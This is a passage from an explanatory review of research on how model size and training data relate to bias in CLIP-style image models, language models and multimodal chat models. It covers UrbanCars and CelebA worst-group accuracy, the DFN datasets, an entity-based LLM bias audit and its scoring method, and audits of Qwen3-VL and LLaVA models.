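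The UrbanCars results suggest how model size could matter for images of people. Size correlated with accuracy more strongly when the background and nearby object fitted the car (ρ = 0.52) than when both were misleading (ρ = 0.16). Sarridis and colleagues infer that larger models are better at using context, which helps only when the context is a reliable clue. Such a model might recognize a female surgeon less reliably in a kitchen than in an operating room, but neither benchmark tests this.

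Training data again seem to matter more than the number of parameters, although the details depend on the benchmark. On UrbanCars, models trained on DFNDR-2B, a carefully filtered dataset, averaged 78.7 percent accuracy on the worst group, compared with 54.1 percent for models trained on an unfiltered dataset of similar size. On CelebA, the same two sets of models scored almost equally, at 78.0 and 77.7 percent. Models trained on two other datasets did differ on CelebA, averaging 81.1 percent with the filtered DataComp-1B and 52.7 percent with the unfiltered CommonPool-1B. However, their ImageNet accuracy also differed, at 77.3 and 54.0 percent, so general ability probably explains much of the gap.

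The DFN datasets show why accuracy and association need separate tests. In the 131-model study, the DFN family had the strongest intrinsic associations. In the 194-model study, models trained on DFN-5B had the highest average worst-group accuracy on CelebA, at 86.2 percent. A filter that helps a model recognize blond men can coincide with stronger links between groups and pleasantness. A developer who checked only worst-group accuracy would rate DFN-5B the fairest dataset.

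### Language models and multimodal chat models

Two audits from 2026 reached conflicting conclusions about how model size affects bias in text generation. *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs* (Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu, 2026) tested 16 language models with 7 billion to more than 70 billion parameters. Each test sentence contained enough information to determine the right answer, and only the name of the politician, country or company changed between versions. For instance, if a country's funding claims collapse when partners check them, a model should judge the country not credible whether it is Sweden or Algeria.

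The average size of the bias was 0.105 in larger models and 0.076 in smaller ones, a small but statistically significant difference (Cohen's d = 0.293). Qwen2.5 72B was also more biased than Qwen2.5 32B. Most of the tests concern countries, companies and political leanings, so they are only indirect evidence about social groups. However, the models also rated female politicians more favorably than male ones.

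Elbouanani and colleagues' bias measure raises the same problem as the two CLIP models. For each sentence, they standardize the scores across all the names, then average each name's score over many sentences. A country that scores half a standard deviation above average in every sentence gets 0.5, even if the model's probabilities barely differ between countries. But a country that is above average in half the sentences and equally far below in the rest gets 0. Larger models may therefore get a higher figure because they favor the same names more consistently, rather than because a name changes their answers more.

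Li and colleagues audited models that judge students' portraits and found that bias did not increase steadily with model size. In the Qwen3-VL series, bias was highest at 8 billion parameters and lower at 4 billion and 32 billion. In LLaVA models, it fell steadily from 4 billion to 13 billion. Li and colleagues suggest that larger models have more capacity to absorb safety training.

The LLaVA result is weak evidence on whether larger models pass on more bias, because the three models are separate releases with different training, and one was designed to critique other models' answers. The Qwen3-VL models are a better comparison, but three sizes are too few to establish how bias changes with size. Lum and colleagues also found no steady trend across three sizes of Llama 2.
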